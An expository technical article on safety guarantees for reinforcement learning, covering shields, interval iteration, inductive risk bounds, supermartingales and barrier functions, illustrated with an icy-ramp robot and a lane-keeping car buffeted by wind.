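# Safety guarantees for reinforcement learning in continuous state spaces: shields, barrier functions and ranking functions

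## Markov decision processes, safety probabilities and shields

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. At each step, a program called the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. This is a poor way to learn when errors cause damage, as when a drone learns where walls are by hitting them. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of agents that stay within stated limits while they pursue reward. One of its tools is the shield, which restricts or replaces an agent's actions so that the limits hold whatever the agent has learned.

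A shield's guarantee depends on a model of the environment. If the model has finitely many states, a computer can work through them one at a time. This is impossible when quantities such as position, speed and temperature vary continuously, so guarantees for robots and vehicles need further assumptions. The ideas behind these guarantees are easiest to see in the finite case.

### States, actions and risk

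The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions for each state, and a transition probability $P(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A reward function assigns a number to each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Take a delivery robot on an icy ramp. It is on the ramp, at the dock or in a pit, and once at the dock or in the pit it stays there. On the ramp it has two actions. If it steers, it reaches the dock, stays on the ramp or slides into the pit, with probability 1/3 each. If it coasts, it saves battery and ends in the pit for certain. The reward could be one point for each step at the dock. (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, use an abstract MDP with these probabilities;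 the ice and the robot are additions.)

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The choice may be random and may depend on the past. The usual aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Safety depends on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state under the policy. A safety specification consists of the states or behaviours to avoid and the largest acceptable probability of violation, written $p$ below.

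Setting $p=0$ requires safety with certainty, which is not always achievable. The overview *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that shares the air with other aircraft. If they behave erratically enough, no manoeuvre can rule out a collision, and a small positive $p$ is the realistic requirement. Bounding the probability of ever failing is also a strict requirement. If something fails with probability 0.001 in every step, independently of the past, the probability of at least one failure is about 63% after 1,000 steps and tends to 1 as the number of steps grows, so no threshold below 1 is attainable over an infinite horizon. The overview therefore often works with a finite horizon, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

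### Before or after the choice

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places for a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from before each decision. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen, passes it on to the environment if it is safe, and substitutes a safe action if it is not.

The list is convenient if the learning algorithm can accept one, as versions of several common algorithms can. Correcting actions afterwards works with any agent, even one that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. But when the shield replaces an action, the environment responds to the substitute, so a learning agent needs a rule for how to learn from the action it proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues considered either punishing the rejected action or crediting it with the reward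 that the substitute earned. Under either rule, the finished policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Whether a shield is preemptive or post-posed doesn't affect the guarantee much. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) defines a shield as a function that takes the history and the agent's proposed choice and returns the choice to execute. The choices that this function leaves unchanged form the list of allowed choices for a preemptive shield. Adding a rule for replacing choices that are not on the list turns a preemptive shield into a post-posed one.

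### The original construction: a game

Alshiekh and colleagues obtained safety with certainty by solving a game on a finite model. The designer writes the specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". The designer also supplies an abstraction, a coarse finite model that must include every behaviour the real environment can show. The game does not use probabilities. One player picks the agent's actions, the other picks any environment response the abstraction permits, and the first player loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state.

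The algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states. It marks these first, then repeatedly marks every state in which, for each available action, the environment has some response that leads to a marked state. It stops when no new state qualifies. The unmarked states form the winning region, and the shield permits exactly those actions that keep the agent inside it whatever the environment does. The icy ramp lies outside the winning region because steering there can end in the pit, so a shield for $p=0$ would have to keep the robot from entering the ramp.

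A water tank example shows why a shield has to be computed several steps ahead. The tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in one to two litres per second, up to one litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for three seconds. Solving the resulting game, which has 602 states, gives a shield that forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add six litres.

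Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield interferes as little as possible. For any action it forbids, some MDP consistent with the abstraction would leave a nonzero probability of violation after that action, whatever the agent did next. They also observed that the shield and the environment together form another MDP, so a learning algorithm that converges on MDPs still converges, provided that the rule for replacing actions stays fixed. The shield guarantees safety only while the real environment stays within the abstraction, because a play counts as won in the game once the environment does something outside it.

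### Computing the least possible risk

A positive threshold requires numbers. Let $\beta^*(s)$ be the least probability, over all policies, of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$. The tool for computing it is the Bellman update $\mathcal B$, which turns one risk estimate $\beta$ into another by looking one step ahead:

$$(\mathcal B\beta)(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe,}\\[2pt] \min_a \sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\beta(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

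For each action, the operator $\mathcal B$ averages the estimated risk over the possible next states, then takes the smallest of these averages. The true least risk $\beta^*$ is the smallest solution of $\mathcal B\beta=\beta$. The useless estimate that assigns 1 to every state is also a solution, because an average of ones is one.

Value iteration starts with 1 on the unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, then applies the update repeatedly. On the ramp, coasting has risk 1, so steering always attains the minimum, and each update replaces the ramp's estimate $x$ with $(0+x+1)/3$. The estimates 0, 1/3, 4/9, 13/27, ... converge to 1/2, the solution of $x=(1+x)/3$.

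The estimates approach 1/2 from below because, after $k$ updates, the estimate equals the least probability of reaching the pit within $k$ steps. This is exact for a horizon of $k$ steps, but for an infinite horizon it leaves out accidents that happen later. If the specification tolerates a risk of $p=0.45$ and the computation stops after two updates, the estimate of 0.444 passes the test, even though no policy can get the risk from the ramp below 0.5. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that stopping early gives a lower bound on the risk, whereas a safety guarantee needs an upper bound.

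Stopping when successive estimates barely change does not fix this. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran two widely used verification programs, PRISM and Storm, on a small MDP in which the largest probability of reaching a given state is 0.75. Both programs were set to stop when successive estimates differed by less than one millionth, and both returned 0.7248. Probability moved through the model so slowly that each update changed the estimate very little, even though the error was still about 25,000 times the chosen precision. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), no sound stopping rule for such problems was known until a few years earlier, and the available programs used rules that guaranteed nothing about the error.

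The remedy, interval iteration, adds a second sequence that starts from 1 and comes down. It needs some preparation, since a start with 1 everywhere would never move. For the least risk, a search through the graph first finds the states from which the agent can avoid danger with certainty, here the dock, and sets them to 0. The two sequences for the ramp then close in on the answer:

| Updates | From below | From above |
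|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.481 | 0.519 |
| 4 | 0.494 | 0.506 |

It can take patience: on Quatmann and Katoen's example both programs needed roughly 300,000 iterations.

### The inductive upper bound

Every entry in the right-hand column is an inductive upper bound, a function $\beta$ from states to numbers between 0 and 1 with $\mathcal B\beta\le\beta$ in every state. This means that one update under the best action never increases the estimate. Any such function is at least the true least risk $\beta^*$ in every state. Value iteration's starting point $\beta_0$ satisfies $\beta_0\le\beta$, because the inequality forces $\beta$ to be 1 on unsafe states. Raising an estimate never lowers its update, so after $k$ updates $\mathcal B^k\beta_0\le\mathcal B^k\beta\le\beta$. The left side tends to $\beta^*$, so $\beta^*\le\beta$.

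For the robot, the candidate bound is 0 at the dock, 1 in the pit and $x$ on the ramp. The condition is $(1+x)/3\le x$, which holds when $x\ge 1/2$. So 0.6 is a valid bound for the ramp, and it can be checked with one line of arithmetic, without iteration.

An upper bound on the true risk is not necessarily inductive, however. For example, estimates of 0.3 at the dock, 0.5 on the ramp and 1 in the pit are nowhere below the true risk, but one update raises the ramp's estimate from 0.5 to $(0.3+0.5+1)/3=0.6$. A shield that limited the estimated risk to 0.5 would therefore have no action to allow on the ramp.

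Checking a bound is thus far easier than finding one, and the check does not depend on how the bound was found. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore had Storm output its bounds as certificates, wrote a separate checker, and proved the checker correct in a proof assistant. Ordinary floating-point rounding usually broke the inequality, and the checks also exposed bugs in their own implementation.

### Supermartingales

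The inequality $\mathcal B\beta\le\beta$ can also be interpreted in terms of probability, and this interpretation carries over to continuous states. Suppose a gambler has 13 coins and bets one on a fair coin toss. The expected number of coins after the toss, given the past, is $\tfrac12\cdot14+\tfrac12\cdot12=13$. "Given the past" means that the history is fixed and the average is taken only over what can happen next, so it doesn't matter whether the gambler started with 10 coins or 50.

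If the coin instead favours the house, so that the gambler wins with probability 0.45, the expected holding becomes $0.45\cdot14+0.55\cdot12=12.9$. The gambler's holding is then a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value. This is true under any betting system. Doubling the stake after each loss, for example, only means losing a tenth of a larger stake on average. A supermartingale can rise on a given toss but not on average, which limits how often it climbs high from a low start.

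If the robot always takes the minimising action, an inductive upper bound behaves like the gambler's holding. If the bound is 0.6 on the ramp, its expected next value is $(0+0.6+1)/3\approx0.53$. The robot reaches the pit only if the value climbs to 1, which is unlikely when the starting value is low.

### From risk estimates to a shield

A shield can permit any action after which the least possible risk is still at most $p$. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* adopts a rule of this kind and acknowledges that it can let an agent exceed the limit. In its example, the limit is 0.1 over four steps, and a policy meets it by taking the risky action at most once. The rule permits the risky action every time because it assumes perfect caution afterwards, so an agent that keeps taking the risky action exceeds the limit.

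Heck and colleagues proved that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs in which no shield can both be safe and leave every safe policy alone, as a shield can at threshold 0. In their example, the threshold is 0.5 and a coin flip sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms has risk 0.5 and meets the specification, while a policy that takes it in both has risk 1. A shield in one room has no information about what the agent would have done in the other. If it permits the fatal action in both rooms, it is unsafe, and if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a safe policy. A safe shield in such an MDP must therefore give up some permissiveness, and tracking a risk budget during execution is one way to decide how much.

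### Penalties and cost limits

The older alternative to a shield is to subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever something goes wrong. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that some finite penalty always suffices to make the optimal behaviour avoid failure whenever that is possible, and shows that this need not spoil the original task. But the theorem is about optimal behaviour, and an agent that learns from penalties has to incur some while learning. In a small grid world, Alshiekh and colleagues compared a shielded agent with an unshielded one under large penalties. The unshielded agent broke the rules while learning, and only the shielded agent reached the highest reward.

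A second alternative is to limit an expected cost, whose relation to the probability of a violation depends on how the cost is defined. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) covers a case where the expected total cost equals the probability of entering the unsafe state, because the agent can enter it only once and incurs a cost of 1 when it does. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, where violations can repeat, keeping the expected number of unsafe steps below $\delta$ also keeps the probability of any unsafe step below $\delta$. The converse does not hold, since a policy with a 1% chance of ten unsafe steps and otherwise none has an expected number of 0.1.

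When costs accumulate, the total can vary widely between runs even if its average stays within a limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which each repetition of an action earns one point and does one unit of damage. Under a limit of 5 on expected damage, the best policy repeats the action with probability 5/6 each time. About one run in six then has no damage, and about one in six has ten units or more. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also lists a stricter formulation, in which the limit must hold with probability 1. Under that constraint, the best policy in the example does exactly five units of damage in every run.

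The sharper difference is that a shield's guarantee holds from the first training step. The Lagrangian method, a common way to enforce a cost limit, subtracts the cost from the reward with an adjustable weight. It ensures safety only once learning has converged, as *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) acknowledges for its own algorithm. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared the approaches on grid worlds, a data-buffer task and a version of Pac-Man, with tolerated risks between 0.001 and 0.05. Their shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training. Two standard constrained methods seemed to learn the limit, but neither achieved a good reward in every task. The comparison somewhat favoured the shield, which had the true transition probabilities of everything relevant to safety, while the other methods had to learn from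 experience.

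## Why continuous states require extra assumptions

The calculations for the icy ramp start from a complete list of states, actions and probabilities. No such list exists for a vehicle whose position can be any real number. Take a car that drifts about the centre of its lane, and let $x$ be its distance from the centre in metres, negative on the left and positive on the right. One step later its position is

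$$x' = \frac{x}{2}+u+w.$$

The car is safe while $|x|\le 1$. Without steering or wind, it returns halfway to the centre at each step. The agent chooses the steering correction $u$. Each step's gust of wind $w$ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25. About 95% of gusts move the car by less than half a metre, but a gust can be arbitrarily large.

### The Bellman update without a table

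For the car, the average in the Bellman update becomes an integral over all gusts, weighted by their probability density $p(w)$:

$$(\mathcal B\beta)(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |x|>1,\\[2pt] \inf_u \int \beta\!\left(\tfrac{x}{2}+u+w\right)p(w)\,dw & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If $u$ is fixed at 0, the first update is still easy to compute. It gives the probability of leaving the lane in one step, about 0.00006 from the centre and 0.023 from either edge. The second update integrates this probability, as a function of starting position, against the normal density. The third integrates the result, and there is no elementary formula for the outcome. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, note that explicit solutions should not be expected on such state spaces and instead look for approximations with a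 proven error bound.

*Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (Grover, Křetínský and colleagues, 2020) notes that reachability is undecidable for continuous systems in general, meaning that no algorithm solves every instance. A real number has infinitely many digits, enough to encode the entire memory of a computer, so one can write down dynamics that reach a given set exactly when some program halts. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Any method with a guarantee therefore has to restrict the systems it covers.

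The symbol $\inf$, the greatest lower bound, replaces the minimum because a best action may not exist. Suppose an agent may drive at any speed above zero and its risk is proportional to its speed. No speed minimizes the risk, because the agent could always drive more slowly. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) gives a less obvious example, with actions 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The transition probabilities in this example vary continuously, yet the payoffs approach a limit that no policy attains.

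A best action exists if the set of actions is compact (closed and bounded, for actions described by finitely many numbers) and the expected value varies continuously with the action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) uses such conditions and a theorem that combines the best actions in the separate states into one well-defined policy. If no action attains the infimum, every action may raise the expected risk estimate slightly even when $\mathcal B\beta\le\beta$, so a shield must allow a small increase.

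### Why samples alone are not enough

Testing randomly chosen states cannot prove that every state is safe. If dangerous states make up 0.1% of the space, the probability that 1,000 such tests all miss them is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. More tests reduce this probability but never to zero, and an agent pursuing reward may steer towards the dangerous states that the tests missed.

Grover and colleagues construct an example that shows how misleading the tests can be. States lie on a line divided into intervals of equal width. From a state in the first interval, the system moves to a target with a probability that depends on the exact position, and otherwise to a dead end. From any other interval, it shifts back one interval at a time until it reaches the first, so the pattern of probabilities is the same in every interval. For any finite set of tested states, one can choose the width and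 the pattern so that every tested state reaches the target with certainty but states between them do not.

A limit on how fast the risk can change rules this out. A function $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if $|g(x)-g(y)|\le L\,|x-y|$ for all $x$ and $y$. For the car with $u=0$, the one-step risk has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.108 within the lane. If we test 21 positions 10 centimetres apart, every position in the lane is within 5 centimetres of a tested one, so the risk there is at most $0.108\cdot0.05\approx0.005$ above the risk at the nearest tested position.

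The value of the Lipschitz constant has to be known. In the example of Grover and colleagues, the probability of reaching the target has a Lipschitz constant, but the constant is larger when the pattern is narrower, and the tests don't show how narrow the pattern is. Some earlier algorithms assume that a constant exists but don't require its value. According to Grover and colleagues, these algorithms converge eventually or are probably approximately correct, but give no bound on the error when they stop.

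Data cannot supply the Lipschitz constant either. Two measurements show that the constant is at least the slope between them, but the function may be steeper where nobody has measured. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) therefore constructs a lower confidence bound from samples and explains that an upper bound cannot be obtained unless every point has been sampled. The lower bound converges to the true constant as data accumulate, so it is a reasonable estimate, but a safety proof needs an upper bound.

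Even when the Lipschitz constant is known, the number of tests grows exponentially with the dimension. A grid with 21 points along each axis has about 86 million points in six dimensions. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) describes this growth as a general drawback of guarantees based on Lipschitz constants, and concludes that such methods suit simulators better than physical machines. Choosing the points more cleverly would not remove the problem for the integral in the Bellman update. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II* (2013) proves that integrating an arbitrary Lipschitz function to a fixed accuracy takes exponentially many points, even if each point is chosen using the earlier results.

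### The usual assumptions

Measurability is the least demanding assumption. Probability theory on a continuous space assigns probabilities only to certain sets, usually the Borel sets, which are built from open sets by complements and countable unions. If the unsafe set is not measurable, the probability of ever entering it might be undefined. Any region an engineer would draw is a Borel set, so the assumption hardly ever fails in practice. But it complicates proofs, because an infimum over uncountably many actions or a union of uncountably many Borel sets may not be Borel measurable. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) therefore allows universally measurable policies, a slightly larger class than the Borel measurable ones.

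Finitely many small cells can cover a compact state space, and every continuous function on it has a largest and a smallest value. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) assumes compactness for its method, which learns a policy together with a proof of its safety. The assumption doesn't strictly hold for the car, because a large enough gust can carry it out of any bounded region. A common fix is to keep a compact region and add one state for everything outside it, as *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024) does. Counting the extra state as unsafe keeps the guarantee valid but causes some false alarms.

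If the dynamics are Lipschitz with a known constant, a check at one point can be extended to nearby points. The assumption fails wherever the motion jumps, as when a wheel hits a kerb or a walking robot's foot lands. *Safe Value Functions* adds that models with Lipschitz dynamics often predict an unlimited time to failure when the observed time is limited, even if the models are accurate enough for control. Smooth dynamics also don't guarantee smooth risk. The noiseless system $x'=2x$ has Lipschitz constant 2, yet its risk of ever leaving $|x|\le1$ is 0 starting from the origin and 1 starting from anywhere else. Grover and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the probability they want to compute is itself Lipschitz.

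Computing expectations requires the noise distribution, which enters every integral. People estimate it from data, and the rare large disturbances that matter most for safety are the hardest to estimate. If the standard deviation of the gusts were 0.3 instead of 0.25, the one-step risk from the centre of the lane would be about 14 times as high. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, replace the distribution with a finite set of samples. But their method requires known dynamics and noise confined to a known compact set, and the guarantee holds with a stated confidence instead of certainty.

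Independent noise makes the process Markovian, but real wind persists from one step to the next. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the wind is drawn once per trip from the same normal distribution and then stays constant. A car that starts at the centre with $u=0$ now has about a 4.5% chance of leaving its lane within ten steps, compared with at most about 0.5% under independent gusts. Including the wind in the state fixes this but adds a dimension. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) points out that any such process with Markovian transitions can be written as a function of the state, the action and independent noise, so assuming independent noise loses no generality once the state includes whatever persists.

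Full observation means that the policy and the shield receive the true state. Cameras and satellite positioning provide only an estimate, which adds a second source of risk. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) separately bounds the probability that the estimated safety margin falls below a chosen threshold and the probability that the true margin becomes negative while the estimate still looks safe. Raising the threshold makes the first event more likely and the second less likely, so the method picks the threshold that minimises the sum of the two bounds.

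Finally, the unsafe set has to be known, which for Grover and colleagues means that a program can decide whether any given state belongs to it. This is easy when the set is defined by the edge of a lane, but much harder when it is defined as "too close to a pedestrian", because people may disagree about the boundary.

All the methods in the table take the unsafe set as given and rely on the true state. They differ in their assumptions about the dynamics and the noise.

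| Approach | Example | Dynamics | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify one learned policy | Žikelić and colleagues | Known and Lipschitz | Known distribution |
| Shield any policy (finite case) | Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Known transition probabilities for everything relevant to safety | Included in the transition probabilities |
| Approximate the best achievable probability | Grover and colleagues | Known Lipschitz constant for that probability | Expectations computable to any precision |
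| Reduce to a finite model | Reed and Lahijanian | Unknown, with a known bound on roughness | Bounded, with a known bound |
| Infer safety from data | Wu and colleagues | Known and continuous | Unknown distribution on a known compact set |

The last row depends on which part of the system is unknown. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) treats the whole system as unknown, so its guarantee again requires Lipschitz constants.

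For their upper bounds to converge, Grover and colleagues must also assume that, under every policy, the system eventually reaches either the target or a known set from which the target is unreachable. In a finite MDP, a graph search can find the states that would otherwise keep interval iteration's upper bound stuck at 1. No general procedure can find these states in a continuous space, or even check whether the assumption holds.

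### Unbounded noise and the infinite horizon

An unlimited horizon causes trouble even if every number in the model is known. With $u=0$, the car is least likely to leave its lane from the centre, where a gust of more than one metre is required. That is four standard deviations, and its probability is about 0.000063. From every other safe position the probability is higher. The chance of staying in the lane for $n$ steps is therefore at most

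$$(1-0.000063)^n,$$

which is below 0.2% for $n=100{,}000$ and tends to zero. The car leaves its lane eventually with probability 1.

Steering cannot prevent this. The agent's best choice is $u=-x/2$, which aims the car at the centre at every step but still leaves a risk of 0.000063 per step. Any shield with an infinite horizon and a threshold below 1 would therefore have to forbid all actions in this system.

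Tkachev and Abate proved a general version for systems without control. A set is absorbing if the process, once inside, stays there with probability 1. If the safe set is compact and the transition probabilities vary continuously, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every state exactly when the safe set has no nonempty absorbing subset. When there is no such subset, the probability of staying safe for $n$ steps shrinks at least geometrically in $n$. For systems with control, *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) reaches the same conclusion, with absorbing sets replaced by sets in which some policy can keep the state with probability 1.

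Compactness is essential because, without it, a system can stay safe forever with positive probability even if its safe set has no absorbing subset. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) gives the example of a gambler who wins one coin with probability 0.51 and loses one with probability 0.49. The set of positive holdings has no absorbing subset, because a long enough losing streak ruins the gambler from any holding. Yet a gambler who starts with ten coins has about a 33% chance of never being ruined, because the holding tends to drift upwards without limit. A car's position within a lane is bounded, so it cannot drift in this way.

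There are three ways to get a useful guarantee for the car. The first is to limit the guarantee to a finite number of steps. Over 100 steps with $u=-x/2$, the risk is about 0.6%. Much of the literature on control barrier functions, which keep a system inside a safe set, uses finite horizons. For example, *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) bounds the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps, on the grounds that unbounded disturbances eventually drive a system out of any bounded set.

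Risk also stops accumulating once the system reaches an absorbing target, such as a garage where the car's trip ends. Žikelić and colleagues bound the probability of reaching a target without first entering the unsafe set, with no limit on the number of steps.

The remaining option is to change the noise. If gusts never exceed 0.5 metres, then $|x'|\le 0.5+0.5=1$ from any safe position, and the car stays in its lane forever even without steering. If they can reach 0.51 metres, seven gusts close to the maximum in the same direction are enough to push an unsteered car out from anywhere in the lane. Such a run eventually occurs, so the probability of staying safe forever drops from 1 to 0. Wu and colleagues proved a general version of this result for continuous dynamics with bounded independent noise, provided that no part of the noise set has probability zero. Some state in a compact safe set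 has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the set contains a nonempty part that no possible disturbance can push the state out of. Finding such a part requires knowing the dynamics and the range of the noise, but not its distribution.

A system with unbounded noise can stay safe if the noise vanishes at a safe point. Suppose the wind's effect is proportional to the car's distance from the centre, so that $x'=x/2+xw$. A car at $x=0$ then stays there. From other positions, the car's expected distance from the centre roughly halves at each step, so the distance is a supermartingale, and the probability of ever leaving the lane from $x=0.1$ is at most 10%. Unbounded gusts do always drive the car out if they act with full strength everywhere, as in the original model.

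### From inductive bounds to barrier functions

The main advantage of an inductive upper bound, that one can check it without computing the true risk, carries over to continuous spaces. For a fixed policy, take a nonnegative function $V$ that is at least 1 on unsafe states and satisfies

$$\mathbb E[V(x')\mid x]\le V(x)$$

on safe ones. This is the condition $\mathcal B\beta\le\beta$ with an integral in place of the sum. Such a $V$ is a barrier function, and capping it at 1 gives an inductive upper bound. The proof that the bound lies above the true risk carries over because integrals preserve inequalities just as sums do. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, make the connection explicit for finite horizons, by showing step by step that a barrier function stays above the exact solution of the Bellman recursion.

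For the car with normal gusts, the true infinite-horizon risk is 1, so any $V$ that meets this condition must be at least 1 everywhere. Barrier functions for finite horizons may therefore grow by a limited amount per step. Take $V(x)=x^2$, which exceeds 1 outside the lane. The gusts have mean 0 and variance 1/16, so with $u=0$

$$\mathbb E[V(x')\mid x]=\frac{x^2}{4}+\frac{1}{16}\le V(x)+\frac1{16}.$$

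One line of algebra has checked uncountably many states, without computing the risk of any of them.

In principle, whenever the probability of ever leaving a region is below some threshold, a barrier function exists that proves it, because, as Abate and colleagues note, the true probability is itself a valid barrier function for that region. In practice, it is hard to find one simple enough to check. A polynomial such as $x^2$ may allow an algebraic proof, whereas a neural network usually has to be checked on a grid, with a Lipschitz constant to cover the states between grid points.

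## Barrier functions: bounding the probability of an unsafe state

While an unsteered car is in its lane, $x^2$ grows by at most 1/16 per step on average. Barrier theorems use one-step inequalities like this to bound the probability of entering an unsafe state, either ever or within a given number of steps. The policy is fixed, so only the noise is random.

### The theorem for an unlimited horizon

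Suppose that $B$ is a barrier function, so that

$$\begin{aligned}B(x)&\ge 0 &&\text{in every state,}\\ B(x)&\ge 1 &&\text{in unsafe states,}\\ \mathbb E[B(x')\mid x]&\le B(x) &&\text{in safe states.}\end{aligned}$$

Then a system that starts at $x_0$ enters an unsafe state with probability at most $B(x_0)$, however long it runs.

For the car whose wind is proportional to its distance from the centre, $x'=x/2+xw$, the barrier $|x|$ gave a bound of 10% when the car starts at $x=0.1$. The function $x^2$ is also a barrier, because its expected next value, $x^2(1/4+1/16)$, is never more than $x^2$, and it lowers the bound to 1%. The expected next value of $x^4$ is about $0.17\,x^4$, so $x^4$ is a barrier too and gives 0.01%. All three bounds are correct, but the smallest implies the other two.

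The proof has to deal with the fact that the third condition covers only safe states. Once the system has left them, $B$ may do anything. The remedy is to freeze the system when it first becomes unsafe:

$$\hat x_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\text{the next state of the system} & \text{if } \hat x_t \text{ is safe,}\\ \hat x_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, state the theorem for this frozen system. Freezing does not affect whether the system ever becomes unsafe, because it happens only afterwards. With freezing, $B(\hat x_t)$ never rises in expectation, because the third condition prevents this in safe states and the state no longer changes once it is unsafe. It is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale, and it is at least 1 from the moment the system becomes unsafe. The remaining step is to bound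 the probability that such a supermartingale ever reaches 1.

Ville's inequality does this. If $M_t$ is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at $M_0$, then for any $a>0$

$$\Pr(M_t\ge a\text{ for some }t)\le \frac{M_0}{a}.$$

A gambler who starts with 13 coins in an unfavourable game and cannot borrow has at most a 10% chance of ever holding 130 coins, whatever betting system they use.

To prove the inequality, we freeze $M$ as well, at the first time it reaches $a$. The frozen quantity still never rises in expectation, so its mean after $n$ steps is at most $M_0$. Let $p_n$ be the probability that $M$ has reached $a$ by step $n$. The frozen value is at least $a$ in those runs and at least 0 in all others, so its mean is at least $a\,p_n$, which gives $p_n\le M_0/a$ for every $n$. As $n$ grows, $p_n$ rises towards the probability of ever reaching $a$, so that probability is also at most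 $M_0/a$. Setting $a=1$ and $M_t=B(\hat x_t)$ proves the barrier theorem.

Ville's inequality covers all times at once, as Cao and colleagues point out, with the same bound that Markov's inequality gives for one fixed time. It requires $M$ to be nonnegative. For example, suppose a gambler with unlimited credit starts with one coin, bets it on a fair coin flip and doubles the stake after every loss. The gambler will eventually hold two coins with probability 1. Ville's inequality would bound this probability by 1/2, but it doesn't apply because the gambler's holdings can fall far below zero first.

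### A limited number of steps

The car with ordinary gusts needs the finite-horizon version of the theorem, which lets $B$ grow a little. If

$$\mathbb E[B(x')\mid x]\le B(x)+c$$

in safe states, and the first two conditions hold as before, the probability of entering an unsafe state within $T$ steps is at most $B(x_0)+cT$.

The proof adds to $B$ the most it can still grow in expectation by time $T$, giving $M_t=B(\hat x_t)+c\,(T-t)$. At each step, $B$ rises by at most $c$ in expectation and the added term falls by exactly $c$, so $M_t$ is a supermartingale. Up to time $T$, $M_t$ is nonnegative, and it is at least 1 in unsafe states. By Ville's inequality, the probability of reaching an unsafe state by time $T$ is therefore at most $M_0=B(x_0)+cT$.

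Consider ten steps from the centre of the lane with $u=0$. For $B=x^2$, the growth is largest at the centre, where $c=0.0625$, and the bound is $0+10\cdot0.0625=0.625$. For $B=x^4$,

$$\mathbb E[B(x')\mid x]=\frac{x^4}{16}+\frac{3x^2}{32}+\frac{3}{256}.$$

The growth now peaks at $x^2=0.05$, where it is about 0.0141, so the bound is about 0.141. The true risk is below 0.005, as one can see by adding up the probabilities that the car is outside the lane at each of the ten steps. The quartic bound is still about 30 times too high, and higher powers soon stop helping:

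| $B(x)$ | Position of fastest growth | $c$ | Bound for 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.625 |
| $x^4$ | ±0.22 | 0.0141 | 0.141 |
| $x^6$ | ±0.38 | 0.0083 | 0.083 |
| $x^8$ | ±0.49 | 0.0078 | 0.078 |
| $x^{10}$ | ±0.58 | 0.0097 | 0.097 |

The quadratic rises noticeably whenever a gust pushes the car a little off centre, although such gusts are harmless. Higher powers are flatter near the centre but steeper further out, and $c$ must be large enough for the position in the lane where the expected growth is greatest. The bound includes this worst-case growth at every step, even if the car is rarely at that position.

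None of this is the theorem's fault, because a better function exists. Let $\tau(x)$ be the expected number of steps until the car first leaves its lane from $x$, with $\tau=0$ outside. The function

$$B(x)=1-\frac{\tau(x)}{\tau(0)}$$

is 0 at the centre and 1 outside, and it grows by exactly $1/\tau(0)$ per step. From the centre, the car stays in its lane for roughly 2,000 steps on average, so the bound for ten steps is about 0.005. No function with a constant $c$ can do better: when the car leaves, $B$ is at least 1, and by then its expected value has risen to at most $B(0)+c\,\tau(0)$.

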